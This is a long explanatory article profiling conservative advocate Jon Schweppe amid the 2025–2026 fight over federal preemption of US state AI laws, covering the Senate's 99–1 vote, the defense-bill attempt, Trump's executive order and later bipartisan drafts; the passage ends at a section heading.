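# Jon Schweppe and the renewed push to override state AI laws in late 2025

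## Who Jon Schweppe is and how the first ban on state AI laws failed

Jon Schweppe is an American conservative policy advocate and a senior advisor at the American Principles Project, a socially conservative advocacy group. He previously advised the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Much of his public work concerns large technology companies and children's safety online. Since 2025, both subjects have been part of a wider dispute over whether US states should be free to enforce their own laws on artificial intelligence.

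The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it on 1 July. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, and on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Congress was still working on AI rules in September 2026, when Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills across the two chambers.

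### From the American Principles Project to the FTC and back

Schweppe first joined the American Principles Project in 2014, after working on several political campaigns, according to the group's biography of him. The group was founded in 2009. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call with Jon Schweppe on Housing Affordability, Tax Policy* (2026), Schweppe called it "socially conservative, economically populist" and said that it had grown from a $2 million organization to one of $20 million or more. He said that it opposes the left on many social questions and parts of the right on economic ones, and that its growth drew it into arguments over antitrust law and whether conservatives should serve working people or corporations.

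He rose to be the group's policy director. An earlier staff profile, American Principles Project's *Jon Schweppe*, credits him as co-author of a 2020 proposal to amend Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The proposal's title, *Protecting Free Speech and Defending Kids*, combines the two complaints that social conservatives most often make about the technology industry. *Washingtonian* magazine listed Schweppe among influential people in policy in 2022 and 2023 for his work on Big Tech.

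FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson hired Schweppe as a senior policy advisor in early 2025. MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (2025) dates Schweppe's announcement of the job to 9 March. He was therefore in government while Congress was considering the first ban on state AI laws. When the FTC held a workshop on 4 June 2025, the House had passed the ban thirteen days earlier and the Senate had not yet voted on it.

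The Federal Trade Commission's workshop transcript, *The Attention Economy* (2025), opens with Schweppe welcoming the audience as a member of the chairman's office. Ferguson thanked him, said the day would not have been possible without him, and announced him as moderator of the panel on age verification, which means making websites or app stores check how old a user is. Ferguson said 23 states had already adopted such protections. These protections were a recent case of states acting on children's safety while Congress left in place a 1998 children's privacy law that Ferguson told the workshop needed reform. They are not AI laws as such, though, and a ban confined to AI would probably have left most of them alone.

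In his speech, Ferguson credited America's light regulation with its technological lead, "particularly in the artificial intelligence race against China," but he rejected innovation as an excuse for leaving children unprotected. Neither he nor Schweppe mentioned the moratorium in these opening remarks. The next speaker was Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who four weeks later did more than any other Republican to defeat the moratorium.

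Three accounts narrow down when Schweppe left the FTC, though none gives his last day. Weingarten (2026), in *People — ‘Project 2025’ contributor steps away from FTC*, reported the departure on 10 February 2026 and described Schweppe as an FTC advisor "for much of 2025." Schweppe wrote in *Fund the FTC*, a post on his newsletter Populist Solutions, that he had served at the agency "last year" and returned to the American Principles Project in February. On 4 March he told The Capitol Forum that he had "only been out for a few weeks." That remark makes it likely that he was still at the FTC in November and December 2025, when the defense bill and the executive order revived the issue, though "much of 2025" would also fit an earlier exit.

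After he left, Schweppe wrote an essay for the same newsletter in which he called the argument for the moratorium "fairly sound." The American Principles Project republished the essay. It is undated, but he wrote it in the days after the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, dates those recommendations to 20 March 2026, and by 6 April Mitchell was quoting Schweppe in the same words as the essay. Schweppe therefore made this judgment almost nine months after the Senate vote. He does not say whether he thought the same in June 2025, or whether he advised Ferguson on the subject.

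### Preemption, moratorium and federal standard

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, explains that this can happen when a state law conflicts with a federal one, or when Congress intends to regulate a whole field alone. Congress can also say in a statute that it overrides state law, which lawyers call express preemption. R Street classified the 2025 ban as express preemption.

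Occupying a whole field is the most sweeping of these methods. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) points out that Congress has traditionally reserved it for heavily regulated areas such as airline and pharmaceutical safety, where extensive federal rules replace the state ones. Congress has enacted nothing comparable for AI.

In this debate, a moratorium is a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, with or without federal rules to replace them. A federal standard is a set of AI rules enacted by Congress. It may replace state laws or set a minimum that states can exceed.

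Suppose a state requires every chatbot to remind users under 18, once an hour, that they are talking to a machine. A ten-year moratorium would preempt this law by leaving it in place but barring the state from enforcing it. Unless Congress had passed its own requirement, no company would have to remind anyone. Congress could also preempt the law by making a reminder every three hours the only rule nationwide. Children in the state would then still get reminders, but less often. If Congress made the three-hour rule a minimum instead, the state's hourly rule would survive.

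Real proposals mix the types. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House plan of June 2026 that joined a federal framework to a preemption of state AI laws lasting only three years. The choice of label also matters politically. Schweppe headed one part of his essay "Don't Call It a Moratorium" before praising the White House plan as a federal standard. The plan would still preempt state laws, but it added a list of federal protections, with children's safety first, and a person can consistently oppose a bare moratorium and support preemption on those terms.

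### The House ban and the Senate rewrite

The first moratorium was a bare one. McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* places it in Section 43201(c) of the House version of that act, the large tax and spending bill of 2025, which the House passed on 22 May. For ten years from enactment, it would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws or regulations that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to R Street's summary. The ban would have covered existing laws as well as new ones.

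Supporters put the ban in a tax bill because Congress was moving that bill through reconciliation, a process for budget measures that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd Rule lets senators strike provisions from a reconciliation bill that have no real bearing on the budget, and a flat order to states to stop enforcing their laws looks much more like regulation than budgeting. The House had attached its ban to federal spending on the government's own use of AI, and the Senate needed a stronger link to the budget.

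Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that a state that enforced AI regulations could not receive federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* describes BEAD as a Biden-era fund for bringing internet connections to underserved areas. Mintz (2025) reported that in late June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the rewrite under the Byrd Rule.

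The rewrite made the ban formally optional, since a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money. In practice, the pressure would have been greatest on states with many unconnected households, regardless of what their AI laws said, because those states had the most to lose.

Supporters wanted the ban partly because of competition with China and partly because of the cost of complying with many different state laws, which they called a patchwork. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the ban would help small companies succeed and was not a gift to Big Tech, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reported. He had a point, since a large firm can spread the legal costs of complying with fifty states' laws over far more revenue than a start-up can. Schweppe made the same argument in his later essay, where he also cited the race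 against China and a wish to keep control of AI away from California's left.

Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. That comparison only partly supports the moratorium, because the European Union limited its members' freedom by passing a common AI law with binding duties for companies, while the House text would have removed the state rules without adding any such duties. Heather wanted a "time out" to discuss the matter federally, but the ten-year ban would not have required Congress to finish that discussion.

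Opponents focused on this gap. Consumer groups and state officials, including Republican governors, warned that the ban would leave people largely unprotected, according to Tech Policy Press, and many senators worried about overriding the states on child safety and copyright. In May, 40 state attorneys general wrote against the ban. So did 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, split equally between the parties, and more than 140 organizations followed in June, according to Project Liberty, a technology reform group that signed the June letter. The even split among the lawmakers is the most telling of these figures. State legislators could be expected to defend their own powers, but the split shows that the dispute did not follow party lines.

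### The 99–1 vote

Cruz tried to save the provision by negotiating with Blackburn, who wanted states to be able to protect what she called "kids, creators and conservatives." Inside Privacy reported that their compromise cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. Blackburn agreed to the new text, then abruptly turned against it because she thought it still did too little for those groups. IAPP's columnist wrote that this split appeared to have finally derailed the provision, and that Trump's populist base rejected the ban as a covert favor to Big Tech.

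The deal collapsed during the long series of amendment votes that precedes final passage of a reconciliation bill. Blackburn then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it. Trump signed the bill without the ban on 4 July, and states remained free to enforce their AI laws.

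The margin exaggerates the opposition. If 99 senators voted yes and only Tillis voted no, then Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Some of the 99 must have liked the idea but seen that it was lost, and the tally doesn't show how many. The vote is good evidence that this text had no defenders left by that morning, but it is nearly useless as a measure of how many senators would refuse any preemption of state AI law.

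Blackburn objected to removing state laws before Congress had replaced them. In a statement that Project Liberty reproduced, she said "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed preemptive laws of its own, such as an online privacy framework and the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would make platforms responsible for guarding minors against certain harms. Cantwell put more weight on the state laws themselves, naming those against robocalls and deepfakes. Both senators voted to strike the ban, though a federal standard with strong protections for children might well have divided them.

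By 2026, the White House was pursuing that exchange of federal child protections for preemption. As it did, it invited several conservative groups, including the American Principles Project, to discuss children's online safety, IAPP reported.

The vote also did not change the law of preemption. The senators decided not to use Congress's power to override state AI laws in this bill, but Congress still had that power. They did not consider whether a president could do anything similar without Congress. Supporters understood that they could try to put the ban in another bill. Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, was still arguing for it that same month in Route Fifty's *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* (2025). By 17 November, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering the defense bill for this purpose, according to *Moratoriums and Federal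 Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a study by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress.

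## The defense bill and the argument for leaving AI law to the states

The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets US defense policy each year. Congress reliably passes it, so members often attach measures that have little to do with defense. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to use it to override state AI laws. Punchbowl News reported the plan on 17 November 2025. Two days later, Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, reprinted the story with a statement that Americans "cannot afford AI amnesty." Opponents on the populist right also used "AI amnesty" to describe overriding state laws without giving AI companies equivalent federal duties.

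Trump backed the plan on 18 November, writing that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted by WLF, the blog of the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). He also complained that some states were trying to "embed DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into AI, according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) named Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as leaders of the drive. They were mainly worried about regulation in New York and California.

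Almost nobody had seen the text of the proposal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA* complained that Scalise had published neither the text nor an outline of the preemption's scope or duration. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, was still waiting for the text on 24 November, and took the late timing as a hint that it might resemble the provision the Senate had deleted in July. Trump's phrase implied national rules, but a copy of the July provision would have contained none. For two weeks, people argued without knowing whether the provision would set a federal standard or only impose another moratorium.

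On 24 November a group of state lawmakers asked Congress to keep any preemption out of the bill. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* puts their number at more than 290, from 43 states, but its party breakdown (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) adds up to 280. Republicans made up about 37 percent of those 280, whereas the lawmakers who wrote against the first moratorium were evenly split between the parties. One likely reason for the lower Republican share is that the president had now publicly asked for the measure, which made opposing it politically riskier.

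Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders faced the same pressure. In June she had said the tax bill "can't include a provision that strips states of their right to regulate AI." When Adams (2025) asked about the new attempt for *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, her office replied that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration. Yet she had spoken out against the renewed push in November, according to the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*.

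Adams reported that, as of 2 December, Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz had been showing preemption language around the Capitol. But Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, thought the idea had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. Scalise gave up on adding it to the defense bill the same day, though he still wanted preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that he conceded the bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Trump signed his executive order nine days later.

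### Schweppe during the defense bill fight

Schweppe has no known public statement on the defense bill attempt. He was probably still at the FTC, under a president who had endorsed the plan, and such officials don't usually publish their own views on pending legislation. His publishing record fits that explanation. The American Conservative lists no article by him between 31 July 2024 and 20 June 2026. The newest post from his older newsletter on Reletter's *Disrupt by Jon Schweppe* dates from January 2025, before he joined the agency. He may still have commented on X or to a reporter. If he didn't, his silence isn't evidence for either side.

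That January post reprinted an op-ed about a Supreme Court case over Texas's age checks for pornography websites. Its title, *Parents and Texas Take on Pornhub at the Supreme Court*, suggests sympathy with a state protecting children through its own law. But the case concerned free speech, and someone can support Texas in it and still think Congress should override state rules on AI.

Anthony Zagotta, president of the Center for American Principles, signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (January 2026), which supports preemption. His organization is separate from Schweppe's American Principles Project, so the letter does not help establish Schweppe's position.

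The argument for leaving AI law to the states therefore has to come from other conservatives, who made parts of it in posts, press conferences and remarks to reporters. Their combined argument is that states are entitled to protect their residents, that AI is already causing harms state laws can address, and that Congress has enacted no equivalent protection, so federal law should not displace state laws yet. There is no record of Schweppe making any of these points in late 2025, and in his spring 2026 essay he mostly argues against them.

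### How far a state's authority reaches

Some of these conservatives would have opposed overriding state AI laws even if Congress passed a strict federal law. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Florida governor Ron DeSantis said preemption "takes away our sovereignty," according to an NBC News report that the blog intuitivefred888 (2025) reposted. This argument is weak as constitutional law, because Congress may regulate commerce between states, but it works better as a claim about who ought to decide.

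In March 2026, fifty Republican state lawmakers made a more modest version of the claim in a letter to Trump, writing that "state-led efforts are fully consistent with conservative principles," according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). They were objecting to officials who had pressed legislators in Utah and elsewhere to drop AI bills. One of those bills, by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It died in the Utah Senate after a letter from the administration. Fiefia then unseated a sitting senator, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. Other issues may have decided the race, but defying the White House on AI evidently didn't keep him from winning.

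The best reply is that states may protect their own residents, but their AI laws also affect people in other states. A developer trains one model and sells it across the country. If California requires certain tests before release, the company can build a separate version for California, leave the state, or run the tests for all its customers. The last is usually cheapest, so California legislators end up setting a rule for people in Arkansas who never voted for them. Schweppe raises the same worry about California's left in his essay. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued for preemption in testimony before a House committee, citing an essay by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier on the "extraterritorial limits" of state AI policy.

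The argument about large states is a serious objection to some state laws but barely applies to others. New York's RAISE Act, which would set safety standards for AI developers, could well change a model everywhere. Texas bars governments from using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits, and Ohio has a provision against marrying an AI system, the Daily Herald reported. Neither requires a company to change what it sells in Arkansas. The argument supports federal control over how companies develop models, but not overriding most state rules about how people use them. The House moratorium of May 2025 did not make this distinction, and would have covered Republican states' laws along with California's.

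### Existing harms and the cost of fifty rulebooks

Republican state officials talked mostly about harm, especially to children. Utah governor Spencer Cox wrote that the country had already let social media companies damage children's mental health and should not repeat the mistake. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, who had helped pass a ban on using AI to create sexually explicit content featuring children, told reporters that preemption "would obliterate the important work we've done." The Daily Herald reported that several families had sued chatbot developers that year, alleging that the products had led their teenagers into mental illness or suicide.

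Those lawsuits make the most serious claims, but the claims were unproven at that stage. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in May 2025 had a broader list, which Adams quotes: explicit material made with AI, deepfakes meant to mislead voters, algorithms that set rents, and spam calls and texts. Deepfakes and automated calls already existed, so they are better evidence that states had a real problem to regulate.

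Supporters of preemption answer that states can deal with much of this without AI-specific laws. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, pointed out that the first moratorium would have left states free to pass technology-neutral rules. Laws against fraud, for example, still apply when someone uses a chatbot to commit it. His objection was to the accumulation of AI-specific rules. More than 1,000 AI-related measures were pending when he wrote, and he expected the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" to hurt new firms, investment and consumer choice. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer" in November 2025.

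The Consumer Federation of America replied that most of those bills regulate very little. It cited Dean Ball, a White House technology policy official, who had counted only a few dozen substantive bills among the thousand. It also noted that some just create task forces or allocate money. California and Illinois had the most active bills but ranked 12th and 34th in bills signed into law.

The reply makes the headline number less striking, but counting bills is a poor way to measure a burden either way, because one demanding Californian statute burdens a start-up more than forty task forces do. The federation also reported that 136 of 219 enacted AI bills, or 62 percent, came from states Trump won in 2024. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62 percent, so Republican states were passing AI bills at about the same rate as the others. That still refutes the idea that the patchwork of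 state laws is a Democratic project.

Thierer's point about neutral laws applies only to some cases. A general fraud law can reach a scam run with AI, but it doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, a duty that arises only once such machines exist. The costs of state laws are also real, though some defenders of those laws don't mind them. Joe Allen, an author and critic of AI, told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, that states should impede the companies' advancement as much as possible. His view gives people reason to fear that states will be used to slow the industry.

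### Why Congress should act first, and the answer from China

The argument for leaving AI law to the states for now, rather than permanently, depends on the claim that Congress has not acted itself. The attorneys general made this claim in their letter, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had given it as her reason for voting against the first ban on state AI laws. But the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, did make it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That covered one item on the attorneys general's list and left the rest to the states.

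Mike Davis, who runs the conservative legal group Article III Project, described the early preemption drive in a broadcast as an attempt at "total amnesty—no federal regulation, no accountability," according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. Enforceable federal safeguards would answer his objection. The California Attorney General went further, telling Congress that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling." States could then pass stricter laws, and companies would still face different rules in different states.

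Advocates of preemption say the country can't wait for Congress to finish deliberating, because China won't wait. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, the industry's $100 million political fund, asked Weigel whether people would rather have the United States or China controlling the transition to an AI economy. If a few months' delay decides which country leads, it is reckless to let a dozen legislatures slow American companies while Congress deliberates, and leaving Americans unprotected from some harms in the meantime may be justified.

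That argument depends on state laws slowing American AI, and its supporters offered little evidence of this in November 2025. In the same post in which he attacked overregulation by the states, Trump boasted that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world. States had been passing AI laws throughout that boom. The danger he described was in the future, which is a fair reason to legislate but a weaker reason to hurry than existing harm would be.

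The China argument also applies more strongly to some state laws than others. A long mandatory delay before releasing a new model might matter in a race with China, but a ban on AI-made sexual images of children would not. Several conservatives who worried about China also favored other ways of countering it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Mitchell that beating China meant limiting its access to American technology, and he wanted tighter controls on semiconductors. The administration, meanwhile, was at odds with China hawks over selling Nvidia's AI chips to China.

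There is also a bargaining reason to put federal protection first. Companies that want relief from state laws have a motive to accept federal duties in exchange, but much less of one once Congress has granted that relief. The behavior of Vlasto's side fits this. Shortly after he spoke to Weigel, the fund's nonprofit arm began running advertisements that asked lawmakers to set some AI standards protecting children, jobs and intellectual property. I therefore think the strongest part of the federalism case is the demand that federal protection come first, rather than the appeals to sovereignty.

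### The objection to a must-pass bill

DeSantis also objected to the method, calling "sneaking it into the defense bill" an insult to voters. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, criticized it in similar terms after the attempt failed, telling Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice on jamming AI Amnesty into must-pass legislation" (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025).

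A senator who dislikes preemption can reject a separate AI bill without affecting anything else. Once leaders put the same words into the NDAA, the senator has to accept them or vote against the year's defense policy. Supporters wanted to use the defense bill for this reason, after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the first ban.

As a general rule, the objection is too broad. Members of both parties use the defense bill for unrelated business, partly because so few separate bills become law. The timing made this attempt worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that both chambers had already passed their versions of the NDAA without preemption, so the new provision would have skipped the stages at which members normally examine and amend a text. The first moratorium had shown why that scrutiny was needed. The Center for American Progress blamed the moratorium's failure partly on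 vague drafting by Cruz's team, which gave it a wider reach than they publicly claimed.

A supporter of preemption could share this objection without contradiction. It would disappear if Congress took up a published bill on its own.

### Does the Obernolte–Trahan draft meet the objections?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the first ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would preempt state AI laws for three years. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the draft would also formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, and require certain developers to address risks before releasing models. According to Kelley, it would also write other existing federal programs into law.

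The draft is a clear improvement in procedure, since it had sponsors from both parties and anyone could read it before a vote. Its substance is mixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* describes a letter from legislators in 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican. The legislators wrote that the draft would override state rules on how companies develop AI models without creating a federal framework to replace them. Their examples were laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and laws against building AI that discriminates against workers.

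The letter overstates the gap, since the draft does put duties on some developers. The lawmakers have a better point about the mismatch, because they read the preemption as covering development of any model, while the duties bind only certain developers. On that reading, a state rule against training on copyrighted books would lapse, and a federal duty to check a powerful model for dangers before release wouldn't replace it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a different complaint from a safety group, which thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

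The focus on development answers the argument about large states, because laws on development are the most likely to affect other states. Rules on how people use AI should mostly survive, but lawyers would fight over the boundary between use and development. If a state requires a chatbot to recognize signs of suicidal intent, a company might have to retrain the model to comply, and could then argue that the rule governs development.

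A three-year override is also very different from a ten-year one, because states recover their powers when it ends unless Congress acts again. Companies that want lasting relief would therefore have to keep negotiating. But three years is a long time in AI, and the expiry date would not help a child harmed in the second year. The draft partly satisfies Davis's conditional view, and better-matched federal duties could satisfy it fully, but it does nothing to address Greene's objection.

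Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state officials remained on edge about losing their powers again. Meanwhile, states were increasingly passing AI rules despite Trump's warnings, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Within days, Axios judged the draft an unlikely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress because the White House was working with Blackburn on a rival package. That package would include the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that the package was "blanket pre-emption." By July, The Daily Signal understood that the two sides were exploring conflict preemption, which displaces only state laws that directly interfere with federal ones. This is closer to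 what Blackburn had asked for in 2025, and it would leave more state laws in place, since states could keep legislating wherever Congress had not.

Schweppe is not known to have responded publicly to the Obernolte–Trahan draft. On 20 June, sixteen days after the draft was released, he published an article about tariffs in The American Conservative.

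## The executive order and the argument that only Congress can override state law

While Scalise was still looking for votes, the White House was preparing to act without Congress. On 19 November 2025, the day after Trump endorsed the defense bill plan, the administration circulated a six-page draft executive order called "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy," according to *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025). An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can't repeal a state law, so Trump's lawyers drafted a list of actions agencies could take against states, such as suing them or withholding federal money.

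Transformer published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The draft was combative, dismissing California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most capable models write safety protocols, as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. In *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), Axios predicted that the draft would deepen divisions among Republicans in Congress, some of whom wanted to protect their states' internet grants. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) wrote that the order then stalled amid opposition from many members, including Republicans.

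### The populists' alternative drafts

On 8 December Trump said he would sign an AI executive order that week. Populist conservatives sent the White House two drafts of their own. Three people described this effort as a "family intervention" in Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025).

One draft would have made "human flourishing," which included national security, middle-class prosperity, family health and well-being, the main aim of national AI policy. It would also have created an AI working group co-chaired by the White House science office, the National Governors Association and other state and local bodies. The other draft covered only "woke" state laws, meaning those that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised both drafts. He thought it extreme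 to strike down every state AI law because of "a few bad apples."

The bid failed, and the order Trump signed on 11 December contains neither the working group nor the language about flourishing. Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the two drafts. Axios reported only that AI and family groups on the right had some input. Joe Allen praised both drafts on Steve Bannon's program, but that doesn't show he wrote either of them.

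The American Principles Project works on family issues, but so do many other groups, and Axios did not mention it or Schweppe. Schweppe has made no known public statement on the leaked draft, the two alternatives or the signed order.

### What Trump told each agency to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

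The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any law that makes AI models alter "truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Other laws qualified if they conflicted with the policy of sustaining American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Almost any duty on a company could conflict with that policy. Two Heritage lawyers, Jipping and Malcolm (2025), warned in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that the effect on the states would depend on how officials defined such vague terms.

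Within the same 90 days, Commerce had to declare states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" BEAD funds, the broadband money that states had planned to use for purposes other than building networks. These funds may exceed $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). Trump also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. Under such conditions, a state that already had an offending law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

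The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, had 90 days after Commerce published the list to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FTC had 90 days from the signing to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had to write a proposal for Congress to enact a national framework overriding conflicting state laws.

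Bullock found the signed order virtually identical in substance to the leaked draft. It dropped the draft's attack on SB 53, which he thought made that law a slightly less certain target, but kept the criticism of Colorado's AI law. It also added a requirement that agencies consult Sacks about their grants. The most discussed change was an exemption for child safety.

At the signing, Sacks said child-safety rules would remain in place, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) also described child safety as exempt from the federal preemption efforts. But the order's exemption limits only what Sacks and Kratsios may propose to Congress, where it also protects state laws on data centers and on the state's own use of AI. The task force could still sue over a chatbot law written to protect children, and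 an agency could still withhold a grant because of one.

Officials may leave child-safety laws alone, as some conservative commentators expected. But Bullock pointed out that states could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child-safety measures, so the administration might not want to spare all such measures for long.

### What Congress's refusal does and doesn't settle

Opponents argued that Trump was attempting something only Congress can do. The Supremacy Clause lists the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not presidential instructions. Agency regulations can also preempt state laws, but only when a statute gives the agency power to make them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that Congress had declined twice in 2025 to override state AI laws (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). John Davisson,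 litigation director at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said the order identified no legal authority for the executive branch to preempt state laws (EPIC, 2025, *Trump signs executive order on ‘national framework’ for AI regulation*).

They are right about the order itself, and its more careful defenders agree. Frazier wrote in *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach* that the order gives the attorney general no new authority and only makes certain cases a higher priority. Frazier also thinks Congress should write the national rules for AI development. The disagreement is over how much the administration can achieve with the powers it already has.

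Congress's two refusals add less to the legal argument than opponents implied. Even if Congress had never discussed AI, the order would have preempted nothing, because no statute backed it. A refusal by Congress matters more when a president claims a power of his own. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Trump would have faced that problem if he had told states to stop enforcing their laws. Instead he told federal lawyers to sue the states, leaving judges to decide whether the laws survive.

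### Lawsuits over interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this a doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, that bars states from discriminating against that commerce or unduly burdening it. Courts usually apply it where Congress has not legislated. Congress can permit states to burden interstate commerce, but only by saying so clearly in a statute. The 99–1 vote to delete a moratorium from a tax bill didn't give states that permission, so it doesn't bar the lawsuits or protect a state law that was already unconstitutional.

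Winning them would be harder. The Supreme Court's main recent decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement. Most of the affected farmers were in other states, and they complained that California was dictating how they raised their animals, but the Court rejected their challenge. Jipping and Malcolm noted that the core of the doctrine is discrimination against out-of-state businesses, and that state AI laws apply equally to companies inside and outside the state. The fear that California will set AI rules for people in Arkansas closely resembles the farmers' complaint, so it is a better argument to make to Congress than to a judge.

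Supporters of the lawsuits prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona requirement that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there. Under *Pike*, even a law that treats everyone alike can fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used this test against proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, arguing that they were unlikely to make anyone much safer.

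Bullock replied that New York's legislators had judged the benefits differently and that courts usually leave such judgments to them. *Ross* left the *Pike* test in place, so the argument isn't hopeless, but a judge would have to overrule a legislature about the value of a safety law to accept it. LawAI, the legal institute that published Bullock's analysis, pointed out that a law that burdened outside developers while exempting local ones would be much easier to defeat.

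The task force can also claim that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, but there were few federal AI regulations for it to use. Bullock added that companies could already bring such cases themselves, and in December 2025 he knew of none against the best-known state laws. That suggests the cases may be weak, though a company may have reasons not to sue a state where it does business, and a federal task force could sue instead.

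### The FTC's theory of deception

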